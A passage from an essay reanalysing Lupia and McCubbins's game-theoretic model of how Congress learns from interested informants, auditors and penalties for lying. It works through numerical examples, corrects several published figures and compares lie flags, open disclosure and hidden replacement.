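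**No institutions.** Proposing is free and there is no informant or verifier. The agent proposes 0.1 because he knows the principal cannot tell his proposal from any other. Proposals are on average 0.25 from her ideal, so her expected payoff from accepting is −0.25. She accepts and actually gets −0.4.

**A proposal cost of 0.05.** Agents whose ideal is within 0.05 of the existing policy no longer make proposals, so she can rule out proposals between 0.15 and 0.25. The average distance of the remaining proposals is (0.25 − 0.03) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.244, where 0.03 is the excluded proposals' contribution to the original average and 0.9 is the remaining length of the line. Lupia and McCubbins give 0.238, which is the answer for a cost of 0.1. That cost would rule out 0.1 to 0.3 and give (0.25 − 0.06) ÷ 0.8. With either cost, she still expects accepting to be better than the −0.3 she gets from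 the existing policy. The agent gains 0.1 by moving policy to his ideal, which is more than the 0.05 cost, so he makes the proposal and she ends up with −0.4 again.

The informant's ideal is 0.1, like the agent's, but the principal thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance of that and an 80 per cent chance that it is 0.5, like hers. There is no expected penalty for lying. Suppose 900 proposals are spread evenly over the parts of the line that the cost has not ruled out. Of these, 150 lie below 0.15 and are worse for her, 550 lie between 0.25 and 0.8 and are better, and 200 lie above 0.8 and are worse.

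| Where the proposal lies | Informant at 0.5 (720 cases) | Informant at 0.1 (180 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 (worse for her) | 120 "worse" | 30 "better", a lie |
| 0.25 to 0.8 (better for her) | 440 "better" | 110 "worse", a lie |
| Above 0.8 (worse for her) | 160 "worse" | 40 "worse" |

She hears "better" 470 times, and 440 of those proposals are better for her, so the posterior is 94 per cent. Lupia and McCubbins give 75.8 per cent for the chance that the proposal lies between 0.25 and 0.8. They divide the 440 cases by 580, which includes all 140 cases in which the informant's interests conflict with hers. But he says "worse" in 110 of those 140 cases, so those 110 should not count when she has heard "better".

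Their own method implies that the total chance of a good proposal is about 91 per cent, not the figure they give, because they spread the other 24.2 per cent over the whole range of possible proposals, including good ones.

The errors don't change her decision. With the exact posterior, accepting after "better" gives an expected −0.157 rather than the printed −0.167, and both are well above the −0.3 she gets by rejecting. After "worse", the proposal is bad in 320 of 430 cases and accepting would give −0.340, so she would reject. She is right to follow the informant on average, but in this instance he lies, she accepts 0.1, and she gets −0.4 for the third time.

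The example depends on two assumptions it doesn't state. First, the agent must know which informant he faces. If he shared the principal's odds, he would expect the informant to say "worse" four times in five, and a one-in-five chance of gaining 0.1 isn't worth a proposal cost of 0.05. Second, checking must cost enough to deter the principal. With the proposal cost but no informant, learning the location of *o* is worth 0.043 to her. After the informant says "better", it is worth only 0.008, because she is already fairly sure. A credible informant can therefore leave her more exposed to a well-placed lie, because she stops checking.

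**When the expected penalty is 0.1**, the informant at 0.1 gains exactly 0.1 if the principal accepts a proposal at his ideal point. By the paper's accounting, his gain equals the expected penalty, so the rule against acting on a tie makes him tell the truth. He strictly prefers the truth once we count the chance that the verifier exposes the lie. Because he would say "worse" and the principal would reject the proposal, the agent does not make one. The principal keeps the existing policy and gets −0.3.

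| Arrangement | What she expects from accepting | What happens | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institutions | −0.250 | She accepts 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Proposal cost of 0.05 | −0.244 | She accepts 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Cost and informant, no penalty | −0.157 after "better" | She accepts 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Cost, informant and expected penalty of 0.1 | −0.348 after "worse" | The agent makes no proposal | −0.3 |

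The penalty does not always make the informant honest. If the proposal were 0.5, he would gain 0.3 by having her reject it, so he would say it was worse than the existing policy and risk the penalty. In the count of 900, all 450 proposals that he or his friendlier counterpart now praises are good, so only their praise is completely reliable, since 100 of the 450 they condemn are good too. A penalty of 0.1 prevents false praise only because this informant's ideal is so close to the existing policy that he would gain little from a bad proposal.

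### Departures from Kreps and Wilson

Lupia and McCubbins modify sequential equilibrium by adding a rule of thumb, changing the definition of consistency and leaving out one part of the analysis.

The rule decides whether the principal listens to the informant. She forms a rough index of his credibility, which rises with the chance that they rank the policies alike and falls with the chance that he has enough at stake to make a lie profitable. She takes his strategy into account and updates by Bayes' rule only if the index passes a fixed threshold. The shape of the index and the threshold both come from outside the game. Lupia and McCubbins analyse only the case in which she listens. They defend the rule as a fair description of people with limited attention, who listen if they expect listening to make the right choice more likely and do not work out every outcome of the game.

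Legislators may well behave that way, but it is not the same as maximizing payoff. In the example with a rare disaster, listening cuts the principal's chance of a right choice from 90 to 60 per cent, so a principal who obeyed the rule as they word it would ignore the informant. Corollary 1 would then hold, but she would lose the extra payoff from listening. If she instead listens because it raises her payoff, the corollary fails. Under this rule, the game also does not explain why the principal listens, which a theory of babbling ought to explain.

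Lupia and McCubbins take consistency to require that a player's beliefs give positive probability to the true state. This condition neither implies Kreps and Wilson's nor follows from it. A legislature that updates its beliefs in the wrong direction after its auditor's reports can still give the truth some probability, so its beliefs meet the 1994 condition but not Kreps and Wilson's. Conversely, Kreps and Wilson's condition allows a legislature to be certain that a rule is good after an unexpected condemnation. If the rule is in fact bad, that belief gives the truth zero probability and fails the 1994 condition.

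The change does no harm for messages that players expect to hear, since Bayes' rule determines beliefs after those messages anyway. (The error in the 75.8 per cent figure comes from misapplying Bayes' rule, not from the looser definition.) Any harm would occur off the equilibrium path, and Lupia and McCubbins state that they do not examine play there.

The last step of the numerical example shows why that matters. Suppose the agent chooses his proposal strategically and knows which informant he faces. As long as the principal rejects after "worse", he never proposes anything the informant would condemn, because he would lose 0.05 and gain nothing. An agent whose ideal is 0.9 would propose something just under 0.8, or 0.3 if the informant is the one at 0.1. Every proposal that reaches the principal is then good for her, and she never hears "worse". Whether the agent at 0.1 refrains from proposing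 0.1 depends on what she would believe if she did hear "worse". If she took it as a sign of a bad proposal, she would reject, and that would deter him. If she ignored it, she would still believe that only good proposals get made and would accept. The agent would then propose 0.1, and the institution would no longer protect her.

The problem is more serious if the agent does not know which informant he faces. The only proposals that any informant calls "worse" are good ones, which the informant at 0.1 lies about, so rejecting a proposal after hearing "worse" makes no sense even on the equilibrium path.

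Kreps and Wilson's definition of sequential equilibrium allows both the belief that sustains the threat and the belief under which it fails. The 1998 version of the model, as Lupia sets it out, uses passive conjectures instead of a rule of thumb. In the 1994 example, passive conjectures produce the belief under which the threat fails.

The claim that penalties deter bad proposals therefore holds when chance determines the proposals, as in the main model, but needs more argument when the agent chooses them. Lupia and McCubbins's broader point, that an agent who expects a better-informed legislature will offer it better policies, is still plausible. For example, an agent at 0.9 settles for just under 0.8.

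Kreps and Wilson's definition of sequential equilibrium also does not cover an agent who can propose any point on a line, because uncountably many actions cannot all have positive probability. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, define sequential equilibrium for some games of this kind and prove that one always exists. But they require what each player observes to vary smoothly with earlier choices, as it does when people see one another's actions through noise. That excludes a game in which an informant or a verifier sees exactly which point the agent chose. A simple solution is to let the agent choose from a finite list of policies, such as every hundredth from 0 to 1, which does not change the model in substance.

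### Bawn's objection: whose views are more extreme?

*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994), a comment published alongside the article, accepts the general model but objects to where its example puts the players. Lupia and McCubbins place the informants' possible ideal points between those of Congress and the agency. In regulation, the informants are usually the people who gain from a rule and the people who pay for it, such as those who breathe pollution and the polluters. Members of Congress answer to both sides and bargain with one another, and agencies also face pressure from both, so the ideal points of Congress and the agency should lie between those of the interest groups.

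Bawn adds that Congress usually knows what the groups want. It is likely to have a clearer idea of how strict the Sierra Club (an environmental group) or the National Coal Association would like air standards to be than of what the current standards achieve. The model instead assumes that everybody knows the location of the existing policy and only the informant knows his own aims.

Bawn gives no worked example, but the numbers above can show how much the change matters. The principal stays at 0.5, the existing policy at 0.2 and the number of proposals at 900, but the informant is now a group that everyone knows to be at 1. The group prefers every proposal above 0.2 to the existing policy and dislikes every proposal below it, so even with no penalty it praises the 750 above and condemns the 150 below. Of the 750, 550 are good for the principal and 200 go too far. Accepting after praise gives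 her an expected −0.208, so she accepts. Accepting after condemnation would give her −0.425, so she rejects, and the agent at 0.1 cannot move policy toward its own position. When the informant's aims were secret, this result required an expected penalty of 0.1.

In the same setting, a group known to be at 0 is useless to her without a penalty, because it wants her to accept exactly the proposals below 0.2, which are bad for her. An extreme informant is valuable when he is extreme in the direction away from the agent.

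This result differs from one in the work that Cameron and Gordon review, where the Supreme Court learns to ignore the frequent dissents of a judge with extreme views. The Court has to spend effort on each case it reopens, so it resents alarms about small deviations. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the principal can reject without effort.

But the principal cannot learn from an extreme group's praise whether the agency has gone too far. The group at 1, for example, prefers both 0.5 and 0.9 to the existing policy. Adding a group at 0 doesn't help, because it ranks every proposal against the existing policy in exactly the opposite way, so the principal still learns only the direction of a change. Penalties are also much weaker against extreme groups. The expected penalty would have to reach at least 0.6 to deter any of the praise that the group at 1 gives to proposals that go too far, and 0.8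 to deter all of it. In the original example, 0.1 was enough.

If Congress is also unsure where the existing policy lies, as Bawn suspects, Lemma 1 still holds, but Congress learns less from it. When the informant says "better" and the verifier is silent, Congress can still conclude that the proposal is not slightly worse than the existing policy, but it no longer knows which limits on the chemical this rules out.

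## How should the principal read a message when the verifier says nothing?

The informant's message matters only when the verifier leaves it unchallenged, because when the verifier reports, the principal already knows whether the proposal is better for her. How far she should believe an unchallenged message depends on what would have made the verifier speak up, which Lupia and McCubbins have modelled in two ways. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, the verifier sometimes tells the principal the truth and otherwise says nothing. In their 1998 book, *The Democratic Dilemma*, the verifier sometimes replaces the informant's message with a true one without telling her. With the same informant and the same verification probability, the probability she should give to the proposal being better after an unchallenged "better" can be 0.40 with the first verifier and 0.70 with the second.

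Those numbers come from the game with two kinds of proposal. Suppose that Congress is undecided about the chemical rule (*b* = 0.5) and thinks the trade association is somewhat more likely to be an opponent than a friend (*c* = 0.4). Friends tell the truth, opponents lie, and there is no penalty for lying. Out of 200 rules, 100 are better for Congress than the existing policy and 100 are worse. The association honestly praises 40 of the good rules and dishonestly condemns the other 60. It dishonestly praises 60 of the bad rules and honestly condemns the other 40. Of the 100 rules it praises, then, 40 are good:

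*bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.40.

Now let an auditor get to a random half of the cases, and see what happens to that figure.

### Open disclosure, lie flags and hidden replacement

Under open disclosure, the auditor publishes the truth about the half it examines, and Congress can see whether it has published. The choice of cases has nothing to do with the facts or with the association's message. The auditor is therefore silent about 20 of the 40 good rules that the association praises and 30 of the 60 bad ones, and 20 out of 50 is still 40 per cent. In the formula, silence multiplies both terms by 1 − *v*, which cancels:

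Suppose the principal gives a claim prior probability *b*, the informant reports correctly with probability *c* whether the claim is true or false, and the verifier speaks with probability *v* whether or not the message is true. If the informant asserts the claim and the verifier says nothing, the probability that the claim is true is *bc*(1 − *v*) ÷ (*bc*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *v*)) = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)). The factor 1 − *v* cancels, so the principal should hold the same belief as after hearing the message alone.

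Congress learns a great deal when this auditor speaks and nothing when it doesn't.

The 1994 verifier works in this way. Lupia and McCubbins write that the possibility of verification lets the principal learn from an informant who has no other mark of credibility, but in their formulas for a silent verifier, *v* appears only as part of the expected penalty *t* × *v*. If *t* is zero, the informant's unchallenged word is worth the same at every *v* below 1. A higher *v* then helps the principal learn only because she sees the truth more often.

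A lie flag works on messages instead of proposals. Ederer and Min (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a detector that marks a false statement as a lie with some probability, here *p*, and never marks a true one. They have in mind fact-checkers who label posts on social media, or an inspection that contradicts a seller's description. If *p* is 0.5, the auditor flags 30 of the association's 60 false praises and none of its 40 true ones. That leaves 70 unflagged praises, of which 40 are true:

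*bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.15) = 0.57.

Here silence is evidence of honesty, because only liars run any risk of a flag.

Under hidden replacement, a true message takes the place of the association's own with probability *v*, and Congress cannot tell which it has received. A newspaper that checks some of its contributors' claims and corrects them before printing puts its readers in this position. Congress now hears "better" about the 40 good rules that the association honestly praised. It also hears "better" about 30 good rules that the association condemned and the verifier corrected, and about 30 bad rules whose false praise got through. The total is 100, of which 70 are good. In the formula, the chance of a true message rises from *c* to *v* + (1 − *v*)*c*, and the chance of a false one falls from 1 − *c* to (1 − *v*)(1 − *c*):

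*b*(*v* + (1 − *v*)*c*) ÷ (*b*(*v* + (1 − *v*)*c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *v*)(1 − *c*)) = 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.70.

In this case Congress hears a message, not silence, and has to allow for the chance that the message came from the verifier.

In the 1998 model, the listener is not told whether the signal she receives has been replaced. Lupia lists verification as a further source of uncertainty, in which "Nature replaces the speaker's signal with the true signal" with probability *v*. In the definition of equilibrium, the listener's beliefs and choice depend only on the signal she receives.

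Hidden replacement and the lie flag differ less than the gap between 0.70 and 0.57 suggests. The hidden verifier changes a message only when it corrects a lie, which is also when the flag appears. But only the flag shows Congress which messages the verifier caught. A flagged "worse" proves that the rule is good, and there are 30 of those. Without the labels, Congress could not tell them apart from the 70 unflagged praises, and it would face 100 cases of which 70 are good, as it does under hidden replacement.

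Ederer and Min also consider the reverse of a lie flag, a detector that certifies some true statements and never certifies a false one. If it certifies half of the true ones, 20 honest praises and all 60 dishonest ones go uncertified, and the belief after uncertified praise falls to 0.25. They point out that a detector that catches lies and certifies truths on the same occasions reveals the facts, whatever the sender said. This is open disclosure. Silence is uninformative there because the missing flag raises belief in the association's praise, the missing certificate lowers it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

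| Verification (all at a rate of 0.5) | Unchallenged "better": good rules | Unchallenged "better": bad rules | Belief after "better" | Belief after "worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Open disclosure | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Certificate for true messages | 20 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lie flag | 40 | 30 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Hidden replacement | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

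Real auditors may fit none of these rows. Suppose the auditor studies the rule, ignores what the association says about it, and publishes only when it finds the rule is bad. Silence is then evidence for the rule even before the association speaks, because the auditor is silent about all 100 good rules and 50 of the bad ones. If the association has praised the rule, the belief that it is good is 40 out of 70, or 0.57, the same as with a lie flag. If the association has condemned it, the auditor is silent about 60 good rules and 20 bad ones, so the belief is 0.75. Congress would accept the rule in either case, so the association's word would no longer affect the vote.

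So Congress has to know what kind of auditor it has. If it mistook an open-disclosure auditor's silence for a lie flag's, it would put the chance of a good rule at 0.57 and accept, and 30 of every 50 rules it accepted on that basis would be bad. People may also fail to draw any conclusion from silence. Landa (2019), in *Information, Knowledge, and Deliberation*, discusses a similar inference that a listener could draw when an argument fails to convince her. She would have to reason from a "null event", and Landa expects less sophisticated listeners to treat the failed argument as irrelevant.

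### False alarms

A fact-checker that never flags a true statement is unrealistic. Suppose the auditor still catches half of the lies but also flags 10 per cent of true messages. It then flags 4 of the association's 40 honest praises and 30 of its 60 dishonest ones. Of the 66 unflagged praises, 36 are for good rules, so the principal's belief that an unflagged rule is good should be 0.55. Of the 34 flagged praises, 4 are for good rules, so the belief for a flagged rule should be 0.12.

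The unflagged figure has barely moved from 0.57. The flagged one has moved from 0, so a flag is no longer proof. Writing *r* for the false-alarm rate, Congress can get both numbers by updating twice, on the message and then on what the detector did:

- The message "better" takes the odds from 1 to *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) = 2/3.
- No flag multiplies the odds by (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, which gives 1.2.
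- A flag multiplies them by *r* ÷ *p* = 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which gives 0.13.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) builds its model around this two-step update. The detector can be an email phishing filter or a liar's signs of strain. Cheap talk is the special case in which the alarm goes off at random, so that *r* equals *p*. At the other extreme, with a perfect detector, the sender can only tell the truth.

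False alarms are a bigger problem when the informant is trustworthy. If Congress thought the association a friend with probability 0.9, the association would honestly praise 90 of the 100 good rules and dishonestly praise 10 of the bad ones. The auditor would flag 9 of the honest praises and 5 of the dishonest ones. Most flags on its praise would be mistakes, and after a flagged "better" Congress would still believe with probability 0.64 that the rule was good. Congress should vote for the rule despite the flag. The same problem arises in screening for a rare disease with an imperfect test, and an auditor who checks only reputable informants will face it too.

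For the less trusted association, the limit on false alarms is 25 per cent. At that rate the auditor leaves 30 honest and 30 dishonest messages of praise unflagged, and Congress no longer has a reason to accept.

The detector can also be informative when the message is not. In what Pawlick and colleagues call a pooling equilibrium, the sender says the same thing whatever the facts, so the receiver updates only on the alarm. If an association praised every rule, and the auditor had the error rates above, an undecided Congress would put the probability that a rule is good at 0.64 after no flag and 0.17 after a flag. A known opponent would not keep praising good rules, though, because he wants Congress to reject them. His honest praise is flagged one time in ten, while a false "worse" goes unflagged half the time, so he would do better to condemn the rule. Pooling can last when Congress's prior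 is so strong that no flag would change its vote, but then the detector is of no use either.

### Why the 0.40 cannot last

All these posteriors assume that friends tell the truth and opponents lie. That has to be their best strategy given how Congress responds, but it isn't for open disclosure with *c* = 0.4.

With a belief of 0.40 after unchallenged praise and 0.60 after unchallenged condemnation, Congress would reject what the association praises and accept what it condemns. A friend with a good rule would then call it worse, and an opponent with a good rule would call it better to get it rejected. If they all switched in this way, "worse" would come from friends about good rules and from opponents about bad ones. Only 40 of the 100 rules called worse would then be good, so Congress would want to switch as well, and the cycle would continue. The only stable outcome is that Congress ignores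 the association and relies on its prior of 0.5, at which it keeps the existing policy unless the auditor speaks. The true posterior after unchallenged praise is therefore 0.5. The figure of 0.40 would be correct only if the association did not notice how Congress responds.

Lupia proves that the basic model has no equilibrium in which opponents lie only some of the time and praise keeps a little of its value. An informant who knows the facts will randomize only if both messages lead to the same chance of acceptance, and if they do, the principal isn't using the message.

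The 1998 book examines how much trust is enough, moving the problem from legislators to voters, who have to choose with little information. It also adds a third thing the listener doesn't know, besides *b* and *c*. The speaker knows whether the proposal is better only with probability *k*. An uninformed speaker goes by the prior and says whatever he thinks will bring about the outcome he prefers. The book's restrictions on babbling and reversed meanings leave one equilibrium, in which the listener follows the message, and Proposition 3-1 concerns that equilibrium.

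This equilibrium has two conditions, which with the payoffs of the small game are easy to state. After "better", accepting must be at least as good as rejecting, and after "worse", rejecting must be at least as good as accepting. (One of the two preferences must be strict.) Both can hold only if a good proposal is more likely to draw the word "better" than a bad one is. Let *f* be the chance that the speaker is ignorant and says "better", which is the same for good and bad proposals because he can't tell them apart. Then

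- probability of "better" when the proposal is good = *kc* + *f*,
- probability of "better" when the proposal is bad = *k*(1 − *c*) + *f*,

and the difference is *k*(2*c* − 1). It is positive only if *c* is above one half, which is Theorem 3-1, and *k* is above zero, which is Theorem 3-2. So a speaker can persuade only if the listener thinks him more likely a friend than an opponent and thinks there is some chance he knows what he is talking about.

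If the speaker may not know the facts, the message changes the listener's belief less, but in the same direction. Suppose the prior probability that the proposal is better is 0.6, and the speaker is a friend with probability 0.8. If the speaker certainly knows the facts, hearing "better" raises the listener's belief to 0.86. If the speaker has only an even chance of knowing them, the belief rises only to 0.71, because ignorant friends also say "better" when the odds favour the proposal.

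The theorems' conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. With a prior of 0.7 and *c* = 0.6, the listener still thinks the proposal is good with probability 0.61 after an expert tells her it is worse, so she accepts it whatever he says. He could change her mind at this prior only if *c* were at least 0.7.

Both *c* and *k* are the listener's beliefs about the speaker, and they may be mistaken. In Lupia's presentation, persuasion requires only that the listener believe the speaker is knowledgeable and shares their interests, while competent choice requires those beliefs to be correct unless the listener already knows enough. An opponent whom Congress mistakes for a friend persuades it as easily as a friend would.

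### How much verification makes up for how much trust

Lupia and McCubbins say that outside forces such as verification can substitute for the speaker's own qualities. Hidden replacement makes the exchange rate easy to calculate. Since the verifier supplies a true message with probability *v* whoever the speaker is, the difference between the two probabilities of hearing "better" becomes

*v* + (1 − *v*) × *k*(2*c* − 1).

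An undecided Congress should follow the message whenever this is above zero. If the association knows nothing (*k* = 0), any positive *v* is enough. If it knows the facts and *c* is 0.4, Congress needs *v* above one sixth. Even when Congress is certain that the association is an opponent, it should follow the message if *v* is above one half, because most of what it hears is then the verifier's correction.

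These strategies form an equilibrium. Congress believes an unchallenged "better" with probability 0.70, so it follows the message. The association's own message affects the decision only when the verifier has not replaced it, and in those cases a friend does best by telling the truth and an opponent by lying. Making the opponent honest would take a penalty, but verification makes enough messages true that Congress follows them despite his lies.

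Babbling is also harder to sustain here than in cheap talk. Once *v* is above one half, Congress hears "better" about most good rules and "worse" about most bad ones, whatever the association does, so an undecided Congress cannot ignore the message. With any positive *v*, both words have some chance of arriving, so the rule that Congress keeps its prior after an off-path message never applies.

A lie flag must be about twice as good to have the same effect. An undecided Congress follows unflagged praise only if honest praise is more common than dishonest praise that escapes the flag, so *c* must exceed (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). This table gives the verification rates that an undecided Congress needs when the informant is certain to know the facts and faces no penalty for lying.

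| Chance that the informant is a friend | Open disclosure | Hidden replacement | Lie flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No rate below 1 is enough | Above 0.17 | Above 0.33 |
| 0.2 | No rate below 1 is enough | Above 0.375 | Above 0.75 |
| 0 | No rate below 1 is enough | Above 0.5 | No rate is enough |

At a rate of 0.5 and with *c* = 0.4, the flag passes the test, so its posterior of 0.57 holds. Congress accepts after unflagged praise and after a flagged condemnation. Friends gain nothing by lying, while opponents get their way half the time by lying and never by telling the truth. The version with 10 per cent false alarms also passes. A friend with a good rule gets it accepted nine times in ten by praising it and five times in ten by condemning it and hoping for a flag.

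When the detection rate is 0.2, Congress puts the probability that the rule is good at only 0.45 after unflagged praise, so it rejects the rule. The honest friend therefore cannot get a good rule accepted by praising it. He can instead call it worse and hope the auditor catches him, because a flag on that lie would prove the rule good. Similarly, the sender's best plan in Ederer and Min's model is to lie whenever the facts favour him, in the hope of being caught, if detection is weak and he can do little to commit to a strategy in advance.

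When the verifier certifies true messages instead of flagging lies, the meaning of an uncertified message can reverse. With *c* = 0.4 and half of all true messages certified, there is an equilibrium in which friends lie, opponents tell the truth, and Congress does the opposite of any uncertified recommendation. Friends always get the right result because a false message never carries a certificate. The outcomes are the same as with a lie flag, with the words swapped. Ederer and Min find the same equivalence of payoffs in their model, and the sender's strategy flips in the same way. A rule that words keep their usual meaning, like the one in the 1998 book, would exclude this equilibrium, and a trade association and a committee seem unlikely to arrive at it.

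Open disclosure can serve Congress better than the other two arrangements, although the table may suggest it is the weakest. With *c* = 0.4 and a rate of 0.5 again, the auditor settles 100 of the 200 cases under open disclosure. In the other 100, Congress ignores the association and keeps the existing policy, which is right half the time, so it makes the right choice in 150 cases overall. Under hidden replacement, Congress follows every message and is right in 140 cases. The lie flag also gives 140. In the payoffs of the small game, Congress averages 0.25 per rule with open disclosure and 0.20 with either of the others.

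Congress is therefore better off under open disclosure, even though it does nothing for the association's credibility. Congress can then rely on the auditor in the cases it has settled and disregard the association in the others. Hidden replacement makes the association more credible, but it mixes the auditor's reliable messages with the association's unreliable ones and forces Congress to treat them alike. The advantage of open disclosure disappears once the association is credible by itself. With *c* = 0.6, Congress would follow the association's unchallenged word under open disclosure too, and would be right in 160 cases out of 200 under all three arrangements.

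### Informants who adjust how often they lie

The opponents in this game lie every time, so better detection cannot make them lie more. Other informants can change how often they lie, so the posterior after silence may not move as the formula suggests. In Ederer and Min's model, the sender wants his proposal accepted whether it is good or bad, and he can commit in advance to how often he will lie. As the detector improves, unflagged praise becomes more credible, and he responds by praising more bad proposals. Until the detector is quite good, unflagged praise therefore stays only just believable enough for the receiver to act on.

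An unflagged statement can also deserve more belief than the lie-flag formula gives it. In Balbuzanov's *Lies and Consequences* (2019), the receiver has the same ability to catch lies, but the sender's interests partly agree with hers and he cannot commit to a strategy. Equilibria in which the sender reveals everything then become possible, in some cases with a detector that catches fewer than half of all lies. An unflagged statement in such an equilibrium is certainly true, so a receiver who applied the formula, assuming that a fixed share of senders were lying, would believe it too little.

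## When does the prospect of verification make the informant tell the truth?

Without a penalty for lying, open disclosure does not make the informant more credible. A penalty can change what he says, and the principal may then be able to rely on unchecked messages.

### The honesty threshold

Suppose Congress knows that the trade association wants the opposite of what Congress wants. The association gains *g* = $10 million if Congress believes a lie about the chemical rule and votes accordingly, and loses *t* = $40 million if the auditor exposes the lie before the vote.

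A lie that Congress would believe succeeds if the auditor is silent, with probability 1 − *v*, and costs *t* with probability *v*. Compared with telling the truth, it is worth

(1 − *v*)*g* − *vt*.

If *v* is 0.1, a lie is worth 9 − 4 = $5 million, so the association lies. If *v* is 0.25, a lie is worth 7.5 − 10, a loss of $2.5 million, so it tells the truth. Since an informant lies only if he strictly gains by it, he is honest when

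*v* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *t*),

which is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 here. If *t* is zero the threshold is 1, because an informant who loses nothing when caught may as well try.

Above the threshold, the association prefers to tell the truth whatever Congress does with the message, since a lie can gain it at most (1 − *v*)*g*. Congress can therefore believe even a known opponent without also assuming that words keep their usual meaning.

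Lupia and McCubbins's Lemma 1 compares *g* with *t* × *v*, so the threshold for *v* is *g* ÷ *t*, or 0.25 in this case. This comparison leaves out the chance that the lie fails, so it overstates the penalty needed by exactly *g*.

| Verification probability | Penalty needed for honesty | Penalty needed by the 1994 test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19*g* | 20*g* |
| 0.1 | 9*g* | 10*g* |
| 0.25 | 3*g* | 4*g* |
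| 0.5 | *g* | 2*g* |
| 0.8 | 0.25*g* | 1.25*g* |

The error is small when verification is rare and grows as it becomes more common. Which lies are deterred also depends on how the expected penalty *t* × *v* divides between *t* and *v*. A 1 per cent chance of losing $800 million and an 80 per cent chance of losing $10 million both have an expected cost of $8 million, but the first deters only lies worth up to about $8.1 million, while the second deters lies worth up to $40 million. On the policy line, the proposals about which no informant would lie extend *tv* ÷ (1 − *v*) to each side of the existing policy, not *tv* as in Lemma 1, which is twice as far when *v* = 0.5.

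The 1994 test is right for an auditor who reports after the vote. A lie then brings *g* whether or not the auditor later exposes it, so the informant weighs *g* against *vt*. Late audits can still deter lies, at a somewhat higher rate of checking, but they cannot stop Congress from acting on a lie that has been told.

### A penalty that is too small

If Congress ignored the association, the association would have no reason to risk a lie, so any positive expected penalty rules out babbling. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state. It shows that in cheap talk the players can swap the words they use and still have an equilibrium. A penalty for lying depends on the accepted meaning, so the same swap turns statements that carry no penalty into ones that do. In *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026), some bidders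 would gain nothing by overstating how much they value an item, so even a small lying cost makes them strictly prefer the truth.

Ruling out babbling does not mean that Congress learns anything. Take *v* = 0.1, below the threshold, and an even prior. If Congress always believed the association, the association would always lie. If Congress ignored it, it would always tell the truth. In equilibrium both sides must therefore randomize. (The convention that the principal keeps the existing policy when her belief is exactly one half cannot apply here.)

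Let *d* be the amount by which the chance that Congress accepts is higher after an unchallenged "better" than after an unchallenged "worse". The association is willing to randomize only if (1 − *v*)*gd* = *vt*, which gives *d* = 4/9. For example, Congress might accept 72 per cent of the time after "better" and 28 per cent of the time after "worse". On average, a lie then brings 0.9 × 10 × 4/9 = $4 million and costs 0.1 × 40 = $4 million.

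Congress is willing to randomize only if its belief is one half after either message, so the association must lie half the time overall. The message then has no value to Congress, although Congress has to respond to it. At other priors the message may move Congress's belief, but below the threshold, following a known opponent's message never does better than voting on the prior.

Raising the penalty does not reduce lying until it reaches the point at which honesty becomes best. If *t* rises from 10 to 30 with *v* at 0.1, the association still lies half the time, and only Congress's response changes, with *d* rising from 1/9 to 1/3. (Informants who can commit in advance to a rate of lying, as in Ederer and Min, even lie more as detection improves.)

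Below the threshold, the message is still useful to Congress only if *c* is above one half. With *c* = 0.4, friends tell the truth and opponents lie five times in six, so the message is true half the time and is worthless.

### Correction and deterrence

Verification can have two separate benefits. It can correct the principal's decisions, and it can deter lies in cases the verifier never examines. Suppose there are 200 rules, half of them good, the informant is a known opponent, and an auditor reports on a random quarter of the rules. With no penalty for lying, Congress accepts the 25 good rules among the 50 audited and keeps the existing policy otherwise. With stakes of 1 on each rule, the average payoff is 25 ÷ 200 = 0.125 per rule, compared with 0 without an auditor.

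With *g* = 10 and *t* = 40, the association is honest about all 200 rules. Congress accepts all 100 good ones and no bad ones, and its average payoff is 0.5. Correction accounts for 0.125 of that and deterrence for the other 0.375.

| Verification probability | Congress's payoff if *t* = 0 | Congress's payoff if *t* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
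| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Below the threshold, the penalty does not raise the payoff, and each extra audit raises it only by settling the audited case. The payoff jumps at the threshold, and further audits do not raise it.

If an auditor deters every lie, its reports always agree with the association's and it never catches a lie. Congress might then conclude that the audits were a waste of money and cut them to 15 per cent of cases, which would reduce its payoff from 0.5 to 0.075. A principal who pays for each check herself is tempted to skip it for the same reason.

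The jump is sharp because everyone knows what the association would gain. Suppose instead that only the association knows *g*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $40 million. If Congress follows the message, the association is honest whenever *g* is at most *tv* ÷ (1 − *v*). At *v* = 1/3, the association is honest for half of the possible gains, and below that rate unchecked messages are worth nothing to Congress. At *v* = 0.4, it is honest for two thirds of them, and Congress follows the message and averages 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from correction. At *v* = 0.5, every lie is deterred. With uncertain stakes, the value of deterrence rises steadily instead of all at once, but only after verification reaches a certain level.

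### Where the penalty comes from

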